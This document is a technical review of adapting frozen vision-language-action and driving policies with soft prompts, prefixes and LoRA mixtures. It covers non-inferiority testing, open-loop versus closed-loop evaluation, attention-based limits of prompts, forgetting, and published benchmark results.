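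Published results often leave out what readers need to check significance. In an audit of robot benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues used published scores to check claimed records on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, and could prove statistical significance for only 19.8% of them. Some of the others may be real, but most papers report only an average, and a paired test needs the result of each episode.

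### Testing for no material loss

A team that finds no significant loss on common cases may have run too few tests. Suppose the policy succeeds in 950 of 1,000 common episodes with the adapter off and in 945 of another 1,000 with it on. The difference is not significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.5 percentage points to a gain of 1.5. In the earlier example with 2% rare cases, a common-case loss of about 0.6 points cancelled the gain, and this test can't rule out a loss four times as large.

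A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team chooses a margin, the largest loss it would accept, and claims no material loss only if the confidence interval rules out a loss that large or larger. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises fixing the margin before seeing the data and basing it on a practical requirement. With a margin of 0.6 points, a team would need about 20,700 episodes per version for an 80% chance of passing, even if the adapter truly did no harm. With paired tests and 1% of inputs changing outcome in each direction, it would need about 4,400 pairs.

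*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) calculates how often two rules would release a harmful update. Suppose the update lowers a score by 0.20, the largest acceptable drop is 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that releases the update unless a test detects excessive harm would release it 56% of the time. A non-inferiority rule, which releases it only if a test shows that any drop is acceptable, would do so 0.08% of the time.

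The gap is even larger when a team checks many groups of inputs. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that was slightly too harmful on one of 32 groups, with 512 examples in each group. The update was released in 99.7% of trials under the rule based on detecting harm, and in 2.6% under the non-inferiority rule. Correcting the first rule for 32 tests raised the evidence of harm needed to block the update, so checking more groups made a harmful update easier to release.

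The stricter rule also rejects many good updates. In experiments on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues kept the old model every time because they had too little data to certify a new one. Keeping the old model is easy with a frozen policy, since the team can leave the adapter off, but the rare cases then stay unfixed.

Trying many adapters on the same test data weakens the guarantee. When Zhang and colleagues searched 100 harmful candidates, they released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials without correcting for the search and in 3.0% with a correction. A team that uses test data to pick a stopping point or the strength of a loss term should therefore use separate data for the final test. Adding trials until the result looks good causes a similar problem. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* offers a test that accounts for repeated looks at the data and needs up to 32%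 fewer trials than earlier methods.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop driving test, the policy plans a path from each recorded frame, but the car never follows that path, and the next frame comes from the recording regardless. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine what it sees next.

Average displacement error (ADE) on recorded frames is an open-loop measure. Suppose a policy drifts left by 10 cm every second. Over a four-second plan with a point every half-second, its ADE is about 23 cm. If it never corrects the drift, the car is two metres too far left after 20 seconds, which could put it among the cones. The open-loop test misses this because every frame starts from the human driver's path. ADE also ignores what lies beside the path, so an error of 30 cm counts the same whether it takes the car towards an empty lane or a worker.

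*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures for 83 planners and found almost no correlation between average displacement error and scores from closed-loop simulation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from published results. The rank correlation between displacement error and closed-loop score was −0.36, in the expected direction but not significant. The comparison covered only seven methods, so on its own it is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

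These comparisons are also between different planners, whereas an adapter changes a single planner. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo in which open-loop loss predicted closed-loop failures within one family of models as data and computing power grew. ADE may therefore be a better guide to an adapter's effect than the correlations suggest. But training an adapter on a few dozen frames is very different from scaling up a model, so the team would still need to check this.

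The NAVSIM benchmark offers a more useful open-loop score. It simulates the planned path for four seconds and calculates

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12,

where NC measures avoidance of at-fault collisions, DAC staying on the drivable area, TTC time to collision, C comfort and EP progress. A plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero however close it is to the human path. For eight methods, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark.

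One of the exceptions was SafeDrive, a planner that had the best collision score of the eight and ranked third on NAVSIM, but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, since Bench2Drive penalises slow driving and NAVSIM does so only lightly. An adapter meant to repair rare failures could therefore look safe on NAVSIM even if it made common driving worse by causing the car to hesitate on every road. Closed-loop scores are also noisy, and the same model's Bench2Drive score varies by about five points between runs.

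Cao and colleagues introduced the second version of NAVSIM, which adds a stage between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The policy plans from a recorded frame, then plans again from artificial views of places where the car might have ended up. The views nearest the end of its first plan count most. The two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single-stage score.

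It also shows how policies perform away from the recorded path. One planner scored 62.3 on real frames and 61.0 on rendered copies of the same views, so rendering did little harm. Its score fell to 44.2 on views rendered from other positions. An adapter trained and tested only on recorded frames could reduce or worsen this weakness, and its ADE on those frames would not show which.

A full closed-loop test is still the more direct check, but it takes a lot of computation at the sample sizes above. Cao and colleagues count 80 planning steps for an eight-second closed-loop scenario and 13 for their method. Testing each version of the policy on 8,150 scenarios would therefore take about 652,000 steps in closed loop, compared with 106,000 using their method. They validated their score only against another simulator, so it is still unknown how well the score predicts driving on real roads.

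## Soft prompts and what they change in a frozen policy

A soft prompt is usually the smallest adapter a team can add to a policy. It affects the rest of the input through attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer, so its effect on a rare or common input depends on how strongly that input attends to it.

### Inserting and training the vectors

A soft prompt of length L adds L vectors to a VLA's sequence of input embeddings before the first layer. Each vector has d numbers, the same as each input embedding. The vectors need not match any word in the vocabulary, so training can give them any values. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* uses a backbone with d = 4,096 and prompts of one to three vectors.

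A training step starts by running the frozen policy on a batch of examples with the prompt in place. The ordinary loss compares the output with the desired one, and backpropagation works out how the loss would change with each number in the prompt. The gradient has to pass back through every frozen layer to reach the prompt. The optimiser then updates only the prompt. A LoRA usually has trainable matrices in every layer, so the gradient reaches some of them after passing through only a few layers.

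In most language models, each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions, so the prompt's place in the sequence matters. A prompt at the start can affect everything after it, but its hidden states are the same for every input. A prompt between the image and the text can't change the hidden states of the image patches, but it attends to them, so its own hidden states depend on the image from the first layer onwards.

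*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) introduced a stronger version of the method, which supplies trained vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. A prefix can reproduce any soft prompt placed at the start, so any limit on what a prefix can do also applies to such a prompt.

### One prompt token in one attention head

An attention head uses frozen matrices to compute a query q, a key k and a value v from the hidden state at each position. The score between one position's query and position j's key is s_j = q·k_j / √m, where m is the number of entries in a key. Z is the sum of exp(s_j) over all positions the query can attend to. Without a prompt, position j receives the weight a_j = exp(s_j) / Z, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values, o = Σ a_j·v_j.

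A prompt token with score s_p adds exp(s_p) to that sum. Its own share of the attention is

α = exp(s_p) / (Z + exp(s_p)),

and the weight on each original position falls from a_j to (1 − α)·a_j. With v as the prompt's value vector, the output becomes

(1 − α)·o + α·v.

The share α is large when the query matches the prompt's key well compared with the input's own keys. Suppose that Z = 9, o = (2, 0) and v = (0, 4):

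| Prompt's score | α | New output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | (1.8, 0.4) |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | (1.0, 2.0) |

The prompt moves the output o a fraction α of the way towards v, a change of α(v − o). If a rare and a common input have the same α, their outputs move the same fraction of the way towards v. The prompt is therefore selective in this layer only if rare inputs attend to it more than common ones do, or if the common inputs' outputs were already close to v.

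*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) described prefixes in this form, which is why *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls a prefix a gate. The gate never fully closes, because exp(s_p) is always positive.

Strong selectivity needs a large difference in scores. For α to be 50% on a rare input and 1% on a common one with the same Z, the two scores must differ by about 4.6. That difference equals (q_r − q_c)·k_p / √m, where q_r and q_c are the queries for the rare and common inputs and k_p is the prompt's key. When the queries are similar, the key has to be long and closely aligned with q_r − q_c. Many transformers normalise each hidden state before computing its key, which limits how long the key can be.

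Training on rare cases alone does not encourage this. In the simplest case, where training adjusts the key directly, the gradient from a rare input is a multiple of q_r. A step that raises attention from the rare input then changes the common input's score in proportion to q_r·q_c. Two frames from the same road share most of their content, so their attention to the prompt tends to rise together.

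Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that a long prefix crowds out the input, while a short one has little effect on a long input. If 1,000 input positions have equal attention scores, a prompt token with the same score receives about 0.1% of the attention. To receive 10%, its score must be 4.7 higher than theirs. A token that receives little attention also trains slowly, because the gradient on its value vector is the gradient on the head's output multiplied by the token's attention weight, α.

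Wang and colleagues trained prefixes to classify emotions, then compared the frozen model's hidden states with and without them on a set of factual questions. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity was 0.88 with 16 prefix vectors, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64. With a LoRA trained on the same data, it was 0.998. The factual questions were unrelated to the prefixes' training, as common inputs would be for a prefix trained on rare ones. Hidden states can change without making the answers worse, so these results suggest a risk to common inputs but don't show that performance on them drops.

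### What a prompt can and cannot express

The attention formula also means that the prompt scales down the weight on every original position by the same factor, so the ratios between those weights stay the same. If a head puts twice as much attention on a lane marking as on a cone, no prompt can reverse that within the same layer. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) proves this and confirms it in the first layer of the language model LLaMA.

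They then trained a one-layer transformer to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but tuning a prefix instead gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not change that.

Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. Petrov and colleagues trained another small model on four tasks without indicating in the input which one to do, so its accuracy on each was about 25%. Adding a one-vector prefix raised accuracy on a chosen task to between 90% and 98%, but lowered it on the other three to 1% or less.

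The paper concludes that prompts do not make a model lose its pretrained skills. This is true once the prompt is removed, but while it was in use, the model lost the other three skills. Some of this loss was unavoidable because the tasks needed different answers to identical inputs. A driving policy has less of this problem because its inputs usually show whether there are cones.

In a 40-layer model, a longer prefix also combined two skills, sorting the digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on a task that needed a new skill, counting how often each digit appeared. The number of parameters does not explain the difference, because in a four-layer model a LoRA with as many trainable parameters as a 12-vector prefix learned to count with 92% accuracy, while the prefix scored 0%.

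Depth loosens the limit on attention. Let t_i be the first layer's original output at position i and μ the prompt's value vector, so that with the prompt the output is (1 − α_i)·t_i + α_i·μ. If the second layer follows directly, its score for positions i and j is proportional to t_iᵀHt_j, where H combines the frozen query and key matrices. With the prompt, this becomes

(1 − α_i)(1 − α_j)·t_iᵀHt_j + α_i(1 − α_j)·μᵀHt_j + α_j(1 − α_i)·t_iᵀHμ + α_iα_j·μᵀHμ.

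The μᵀHt_j term depends on the content at position j, so a prompt can make later layers attend more to every position with a certain feature, such as a patch that looks like a cone. Unlike full fine-tuning, a prompt cannot change H, which determines how the contents of two positions jointly affect the score.

Wang and colleagues found that prefixes visibly changed the attention patterns in the last layer of large language models, as this derivation allows. They showed this on one example from each of two datasets, which is evidence that the effect exists but little evidence of its usual size.

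Two other studies found related limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, for some pairs of examples that share a token, no prompt can make a one-layer transformer produce the correct output for both. This limit could matter for driving because a rare and a common frame from the same road share much of their content, although a real policy has many more layers. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) tested soft prompts on a network that predicted the tosses of coins with unknown bias. The prompts improved its predictions for new sets of coins but could not fully adapt it to a set with only two possible biases. Changing the weights allowed more flexibility.

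These limits come from the frozen weights and would differ in another model. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer that uses its prompt as a lookup table, letting a single prompt vector specify any response to each possible input token. Ordinary pretraining is unlikely to produce such a model. A prompt is most promising when the policy already has the skill it needs, as with a driving policy that detects cones but plans its path from the lane markings.

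### Placement, starting values and length

*Your Model Already Knows*, from September 2026, ran its main experiments on object detection, using a frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and 20 collections of specialised images, such as aerial photographs and industrial parts. For each collection, it trained a separate prompt on ten labelled images and scored the results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. The frozen model scored 10.8, and the trained prompts raised this to 14.2. Written instructions gave 11.3, and the best automated search for a written prompt gave 12.5.

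To choose a placement, they tried all six orders of image, prompt and text on nine of the collections:

| Order of the sequence | Average score |
|---|---|
| Image, prompt, text | 12.4 |
| Prompt, image, text | 9.6 |
| Image, text, prompt | 9.2 |
| Frozen model, no prompt | 8.9 |
| Text, prompt, image | 8.7 |
| Text, image, prompt | 7.5 |
| Prompt, text, image | 6.9 |

The study's explanation is that a prompt between image and text can attend to every image patch, and every text token can attend to it, while a prompt at the start has nothing before it to attend to. This agrees with the attention formula, because a prompt placed after the image can have a different value vector for each image. The three orders that did worse than no prompt all put the text before the image, which may itself have lowered the score. The study's abstract gives lower averages for this comparison, 10.0 for the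 best placement and 8.4 for a prompt at the start.

The starting values also seemed to matter. Prompts that began as the embedding of a single space averaged 12.4, compared with 9.9 for random values and 9.6 for words describing the task. Starting with a space is meant to leave the meaning of the input unchanged. The model then starts close to its frozen behaviour, rather than exactly at it as the study says, because even a space takes a little attention from the other positions.

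No single prompt length worked in every domain, and a wrong one could lower the score sharply. On one collection of plant images, a prompt of eight vectors lowered the frozen model's score from 27.6 to 5.9. On a benchmark of rare object types, one vector raised the score from 22.4 to 25.7, while three lowered it to 20.7. The study recommends trying several lengths for each new domain, including a length of zero as a control.

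All of these comparisons used single training runs, and the results depended heavily on the random seed. The researchers later retrained their recommended setup with two more seeds. Averaged over eight collections, leaving out one on which every method scored close to zero, the original seed scored 14.0. The other two scored 9.8 and 10.2, about the same as the frozen model without a prompt, which scored 10.0.

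Retesting the same trained prompts changed their scores by less than a point, so the variation came from training. The researchers seem to have chosen the placement, starting values and lengths from runs with the original seed, which would favour settings that happened to suit that seed, another case of regression to the mean. On the same eight collections, a prompt at the start scored about 10.8 with the original seed, so the advantage of placing it after the image could be mostly luck.

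Choosing settings on held-out data did not solve the problem. For a second model, Gemma-4-12B, the researchers set aside some of each collection's few labelled images and used them to choose the prompt's length, placement and training settings. The chosen prompts beat the frozen model by an average of 11.0 points on those images but by only 0.8 on the test images, where they did worse than the frozen model on three of eight collections. A team with only a few dozen rare cases would have the same difficulty.

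### Detection scores and forgetting compared with LoRA

The best LoRA in the study, with rank 64 and 174.6 million trainable parameters, also averaged 14.2, but the two methods differed widely on some kinds of images. LoRA scored 20.2 on aerial images, compared with 9.0 for the prompts, but only 9.6 on sports images, compared with 13.8. Over the three seeds and eight collections, LoRA averaged 12.3 and the prompts 11.3. LoRA was ahead on five of the eight collections, and its scores varied less between seeds on six of the eight.

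It is hard to tell how well the researchers trained the LoRA, because one appendix describes 30 passes through the data in batches of 32 and another describes 70 steps in batches of two. A rank-32 LoRA reached 14.8 with written instructions added to the input, but the study did not test soft prompts with those instructions.

Neither method helped on medical images. Every adapter scored 1.0 or less there, while a specialised detector trained on the same ten images per collection reached 35.3. The researchers suggest that the backbone had never learned what it needed, which would fit the limits that Petrov and colleagues found for prompts. LoRA can learn new skills in principle, but ten images may be too few for it to do so.

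The 35% loss in visual question answering mentioned earlier came from the rank-64 LoRA. It scored about 24 on NaturalBench, a set of difficult questions about images, compared with 37.1 for the frozen model. The largest LoRA, with rank 128, lost 56% and scored about 16. LoRAs don't always cause such losses. A rank-4 LoRA trained on one collection changed average accuracy at finding described objects by only 0.01 points, though that was a different and perhaps easier test.

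The soft prompts caused no loss in question answering, but only because the software left them out during these questions while the LoRA stayed on. The study did not measure question answering with a prompt on. The changes in hidden states that Wang and colleagues found suggest that the loss with a prompt on could be substantial.

Each prompt is stored as a few extra entries in the model's vocabulary, and users switch between prompts by including or omitting those entries in a request. In a car, no request marks the start of a work zone, so a prompt for work zones needs either a gate that turns it on and off or low attention from ordinary frames.

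The trained prompts also worked to some extent on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, raising the average score from 9.9 to 10.7 without retraining. They helped on 13 collections and hurt on 7, so a team that updates its backbone would need to retest its old prompts and probably retrain them.

### Prompts on a frozen robot policy

The same study tested soft prompts on π0.5, which combines a vision-language model with a smaller network called the action expert. The action expert attends to the vision-language model's hidden states and produces the robot's movements. The researchers used three simulated kitchen tasks and trained each adapter on ten demonstrations of its task:

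| | Move object to cabinet | Turn on tap | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 5.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| Prompt on vision-language model only | 1.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Prompt on both networks | 23.3% | 31.7% | 21.7% |
| Prompt on both, stopped early | not tested | not tested | 45.0% |
| LoRA on vision-language model only | 23.3% | 21.7% | 66.7% |
| LoRA on both networks | 26.7% | 26.7% | 78.3% |

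Each figure comes from 60 trials, 20 for each of three seeds. Successes rose from 3 (5.0%) to 14 on the first task and from 3 (5.0%) to 19 on the second, and these increases are unlikely to be due to chance. On these two tasks, the prompts did about as well as LoRA and had roughly 1/400 as many trainable parameters. Success on the cabinet task ranged from 10% to 30% depending on the seed.

The study attributes the failure of the first prompt to its placement. The loss depends on the action expert's output, so a prompt in the vision-language model can affect the loss only indirectly, through attention. But a LoRA on the vision-language model acts through the same attention and reached 23.3%, so the indirect route alone can't explain the failure. A LoRA changes the computation in every layer, which probably makes it easier to affect the action expert's output through attention.

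The prompt fitted the demonstrations for the drawer task as well as it fitted those for the other two tasks, yet the policy did worse. The researchers argue that the prompt shifts the policy's behaviour everywhere, replacing movements that already worked with ones overfitted to ten demonstrations. The attention formula makes this plausible, because nothing in the training keeps α low where the policy already succeeds. Random starting values may also have contributed. The action expert has no vocabulary, and so no embedding for a space, and the researchers started its prompt vectors at random. Testing the policy with the untrained prompt would show how much harm the random values did.

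The decline of five trials may also be due to chance. Stopping after 750 of 2,000 steps gave 27 successes (45.0%), against 18 for the frozen policy. The researchers chose that stopping point from trials with one seed before running all three, so 45.0% is probably a little too high. LoRA did much better, with 40 and 47 successes. All the methods faced identical scenes, so a paired test would be more informative, but the study reports only averages.

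The researchers tested each adapter only on the task they had trained it for. The results therefore show that a prompt can improve the policy's performance on a task it usually fails, but not how that prompt would affect a task the policy handles well.

### Prompts trained by reinforcement learning

A team may have no demonstrations of its rare cases, only a record of whether each attempt succeeded. In *Lightweight Adaptation of Pretrained Robot Manipulation Systems*, a student thesis at Brown University, Lalani (2026) tried to train prompts from such records alone. The frozen policy was OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that already succeeded in 79.0% of trials over ten simulated tasks. Lalani chose the task of opening a drawer and putting a bowl inside, on which OpenVLA succeeded in 54% of 50 trials.

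One version of the prompt added trained vectors to the first 16 embeddings of the instruction instead of inserting new embeddings. The vectors started at zero, so the policy was unchanged before training. During 43 steps of reinforcement learning, the success rate varied between 12.5% and 62.5% with no upward trend. With another prompt of this type, which Lalani first trained on demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 48% of trials. Further reinforcement learning brought no steady improvement.

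The other version was a prefix of 16 trained keys and values in each of the 32 layers. After reinforcement learning, two saved copies succeeded in 19 and 18 of 50 trials (38% and 36%), compared with 27 (54%) for the frozen policy. The 95% intervals overlap. The frozen policy succeeded in only 45.6% of trials in a separate test of 500, so the true decline may be smaller than it looks.

The training signal was very noisy. Each training step in the first version compared eight attempts from different starting positions, and the frozen policy's success rate ranged from 0% to 80% across those positions. An attempt could succeed because of an easy start, and training would still reinforce its actions. For the prefix, Lalani used only the 17 easiest starting positions, which reduced this problem but made training less like the test.

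The prefix's initialization may also have caused some of the decline before training began. Its value vectors started at zero, which shrinks the output of every head from o to (1 − α)·o, although the thesis describes this as leaving the policy unchanged. Lalani also chose the starting keys to attract attention, which makes α larger.

The experiments can't establish Lalani's conclusion that the frozen backbone limits what a prompt can achieve, because both long runs ended early, one when a computer stopped responding. They are better evidence that a few dozen steps of reinforcement learning with such a noisy signal are not enough to train a prompt.

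## Low-rank adapters and mixtures of adapters

A soft prompt can affect a frozen policy only through attention. A LoRA changes what the policy's weight matrices compute, which gives it more ways to correct the policy's outputs on rare inputs but also to disturb them on common ones.

### The update and its rank

For a frozen matrix W, a layer with a LoRA computes

(W + (α/r)·BA)h,

where h is the hidden state entering the layer, A has r rows and B has r columns. The rank is r, and α is a fixed scaling number, unrelated to the attention share written as α above. In the standard recipe, which Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) describe in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, A starts with random values and B starts at zero.

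The product Ah is a list of r numbers, each measuring one feature of the hidden state. B turns each number into a shift of the output in one direction. With rank one, the correction is α(a·h)b, so the output always shifts along b, and only the amount depends on the input. Rank therefore limits how many features the correction can depend on and how many directions it can move the output in. It doesn't limit the size of the correction, because training can make the entries of A and B large.

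Even a rank-one LoRA can correct a rare input without changing a common one, if a·h is large for the rare input and zero for the common one. The correction (0.5, 2.5) in the earlier lane example, which moved only the rare-case path, had rank one. But training on rare cases alone does little to favour such a solution. Because B starts at zero, the first gradient step changes only B, and it shifts the output for a common input in proportion to (Ah_r)·(Ah_c). For a random A, this is on average proportional to h_r·h_c, so LoRA initially affects common inputs through overlapping hidden states, as full fine-tuning does.

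A robot policy may not need a high-rank adapter to learn new tasks. Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie (2026), in *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested LoRA ranks from 8 to 256 on a real robot arm and found that performance stopped improving at rank 32, although they also fine-tuned the whole vision encoder in those runs.

### Reach, merging and removal

If a frozen head attends more to a lane marking than to a cone, a LoRA on its query or key matrix can reverse that order by changing the attention scores, which no prompt can do within the same layer. In a later layer, a LoRA can also use features that earlier layers have computed, such as whether something blocks the lane. Rare and common inputs may overlap less there than in the input embeddings.

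A LoRA can disturb common inputs more easily than a prompt can. A prompt can move a head's output no further than the prompt's value vector, whereas a LoRA's shift grows with a·h and has no such limit. Any input for which Ah is not zero gets some correction in every adapted layer, and each later layer receives hidden states that earlier corrections have changed.

Merging a LoRA into W leaves the policy as fast as the original, but keeping it separate slows the policy down. Tang and colleagues measured 33.4 output tokens per second on a two-billion-parameter driving model without an adapter and 21.0 with an unmerged one.

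Removable adapters suit robots when the current task is known. *TAIL* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) loads a separate adapter for each task. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a library of specialists built this way.

### Learning rate, rank and forgetting

In 2024, Biderman and colleagues reported that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning and also forgets less. Much of that result depended on the choice of learning rate. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B with both methods at many learning rates and saved copies during training. For every LoRA copy, there was a fully fine-tuned copy that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. When they kept only the learning rate at which each method learned most, they reproduced the 2024 result. These models are small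 or old, so the ranking could differ for a current policy.

A high learning rate causes more forgetting even when the model fits the new data equally well. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found this in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, using four language models with a billion parameters each. Their explanation is that doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the change in the model's hidden states but less than doubles the reduction in loss. Reaching the same loss in large steps therefore changes the hidden states more than reaching it in small ones.

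Methods are hard to compare fairly because their best learning rates differ. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 0.001 for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, at least ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A study that uses one rate for both may train one of them badly. Comparisons between ranks can also be unfair, because the best learning rate can depend on how the scaling factor α changes with the rank r. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) identifies combinations of scaling and starting values that keep the best rate about the same at every rank.

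A very low rank may add to forgetting. Liu, Wang and Zhang found that higher ranks generally gave a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues offer a possible reason. They found that, among the directions each weight matrix amplifies most, LoRA added new ones almost unrelated to any in the original matrix. These "intruder dimensions" were common at low ranks and absent at a rank of 2,048. Shrinking them after training reduced forgetting and barely affected performance on the new task.

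LoRA still reduced forgetting in other experiments. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a language model learned several tasks in turn and lost 0.6% on earlier ones with LoRA, compared with 19.9% with full fine-tuning. But its final average accuracy was also lower with LoRA, at 59.5% against 64.5%, so it had learned less. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), when models learned equally well with both methods, they also forgot similar amounts. On one set of medical questions, forgetting was 50.4% with LoRA and 46.5% with full fine-tuning.

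Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, found that LoRA preserved much more of an image model's original accuracy than full fine-tuning did, with similar accuracy on the new task. After training on satellite images with LoRA, the model reached 95.2% on the new task and kept 86.4% of its original accuracy on a set of everyday images. With full fine-tuning, it reached 97.2% and kept 41.2%. Xia then averaged the fully fine-tuned weights with the original ones, which gave 94.5% on the new task and kept 90.8% of the original accuracy. Full fine-tuning could therefore match LoRA's tradeoff once part of the weight change was undone, which suggests that low rank was not essential to it.

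Longer training also increases forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), LoRA performed best on new mathematics problems after about 12 passes through the data, but by then it had lost around 5.5 points on other tasks.

### Forgetting in driving models

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, tested whether vision-language models still notice unusual objects after training on driving data. They trained LoRAs for six models on scenes from 15 sources, then tested the adapted models on 1,000 unusual scenes. The models kept 43% to 71% of their original ability to report the important objects.

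For one model with three billion parameters, LoRA kept 64.6% and full fine-tuning 64.3%, so LoRA gave almost no protection. It also learned less, since the score on traffic questions fell from 28.7 to 22.3 with LoRA but rose to 35.4 with full fine-tuning.

Mao and colleagues argue that varied training data reduces forgetting. Two released models trained on 13 driving datasets had retention of 71% and 74%, while four trained on a single dataset had between 32% and 54%. These models started from different backbones, which could account for much of the gap. With the backbone and method held fixed, moving to the larger and more varied dataset raised retention only from 76% to 79%.

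### Training on ordinary driving

CoLT-Drive, the benchmark by Tang and colleagues at NVIDIA, tests a driving model's decisions about unusual objects, such as a deer, a shopping cart or a fallen tree. An image generator added the objects, usually 15 to 35 metres ahead. Half of the images keep the surrounding traffic, and the other half show the same scenes without it.

The model sees one image, the car's recent motion and a navigation command. It chooses one of five speed actions, such as slowing down or stopping, and one of five lateral actions, such as keeping its lane or nudging left. An answer counts as correct only if the reviewers listed that pair of actions as acceptable. If a dog is on the left of the lane, for example, the car has to nudge right.

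Tang and colleagues trained a LoRA for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on about 200,000 samples of ordinary driving, with none of the benchmark's images. They then tried two remedies for the damage it caused:

| Model | Ordinary driving | Rare objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.4% | 50.3% |
| LoRA trained on ordinary driving | 58.3% | 32.4% |
| Interpolated weights | 55.9% | 53.0% |
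| Interpolated weights with routed adapters | 52.8% | 60.8% |

The LoRA raised accuracy on ordinary driving by 45.9 points and lowered it on rare objects by 17.9 points. Improving a policy on common inputs can therefore also make it worse on rare ones. This is consistent with the overlap argument, because h_r·h_c is the same whichever input the policy trains on.

The low starting score on ordinary driving exaggerates the gain. Always answering "slow down, keep lane" would score 24.7% there, twice the original model's score. Each ordinary image has only one correct pair, while rare-object images often have several, so the two columns are not directly comparable. The original model did better on the rare objects than on ordinary driving, so many of them are not rare cases in the strict sense.

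The LoRA may have learned to rely on other cars. When Tang and colleagues removed the traffic, the LoRA's accuracy on rare objects fell from 34.6% to 30.2%, while the original model's rose from 48.7% to 52.0%. In ordinary driving, a slowing car ahead is often a good reason to slow down, but that cue doesn't help when the only thing in the lane is a shopping cart.

### Interpolating the weights

The first remedy merges the LoRA into the model and then moves most of the way back to the original weights. For each original weight matrix θ₀ and its driving-tuned version θ_D, spherical interpolation gives

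[sin((1 − t)Ω)·θ₀ + sin(tΩ)·θ_D] / sin Ω,

where Ω is the angle between the two matrices, treated as long vectors, and t is the fraction of the way towards θ_D. When Ω is small, this is almost the same as the weighted average (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ_D. For a LoRA, that average equals W + t(α/r)·BA, which is the same adapter at a fraction t of its strength.

With t = 0.08, Tang and colleagues' interpolated model kept 95% of the gain on ordinary driving and did slightly better than the original on rare objects. By the quadratic estimate, it should have kept only 8% of the gain and under 1% of the harm. One plausible explanation is that the original model often failed on ordinary driving because it didn't follow the conventions of the labels, which a slight change could fix. If so, the full-strength LoRA had gone much further than it needed to.

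The result was less favourable on a written test of 1,292 questions from US driving exams. The original model scored 79.6%, the LoRA 74.1% and the interpolated model 75.2%, so applying only 8% of the LoRA's change caused 80% of its loss in accuracy. A team that uses interpolation should therefore test several abilities, because the best value of t for one may be poor for another.

### Routed adapters

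The second remedy freezes the interpolated model and adds a mixture of six LoRAs, called experts, to its last ten layers. A small router looks at each hidden state h and gives the experts weights π₁ to π₆ that sum to one. The layer then computes

Wh + (α/r)·Σ π_e(h)·B_e A_e h.

One expert can handle turns while another handles emergencies, so an update for one situation need not affect the other as much. But the router's weights are always positive, so the router cannot turn off all the experts. Unlike an on-off gate, the mixture therefore applies corrections on ordinary inputs too, and accuracy on ordinary driving fell from 55.9% to 52.8%.

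During training, Tang and colleagues also gave the router a label that classified the correct action as routine, a maneuver such as a turn, or a reaction such as braking. An extra loss term encouraged different mixtures for the three types. During testing, the router used the hidden states without this label.

They removed one part at a time and measured accuracy on the rare-object images with traffic:

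| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 60.1% |
| Single, smaller LoRA instead of the mixture | 57.1% |
| No labels for the router | 55.3% |
| No weight interpolation | 55.1% |
| No structured written instructions | 43.8% |

The written instructions to identify the hazard before choosing an action mattered more than any change to the weights. The mixture did worse than the single LoRA when the router had no labels, so having several experts was not enough by itself.

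The full mixture has more parameters than the single LoRA in this table, so Tang and colleagues also trained one LoRA of rank 48, which matches six experts of rank 8. Over four random seeds, the mixture averaged 59.7% and the rank-48 LoRA 55.5%. The mixture scored higher with every seed, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 3.3 to 5.1 points. This is good evidence for the router and its labels together, but it covers only rare objects, so it doesn't show how the rank-48 LoRA would do on ordinary driving. Variation across seeds also doesn't reflect the uncertainty from having only 29 scenes. Tang and colleagues had already tried other designs on the same benchmark, so the mixture's score may be slightly too high.

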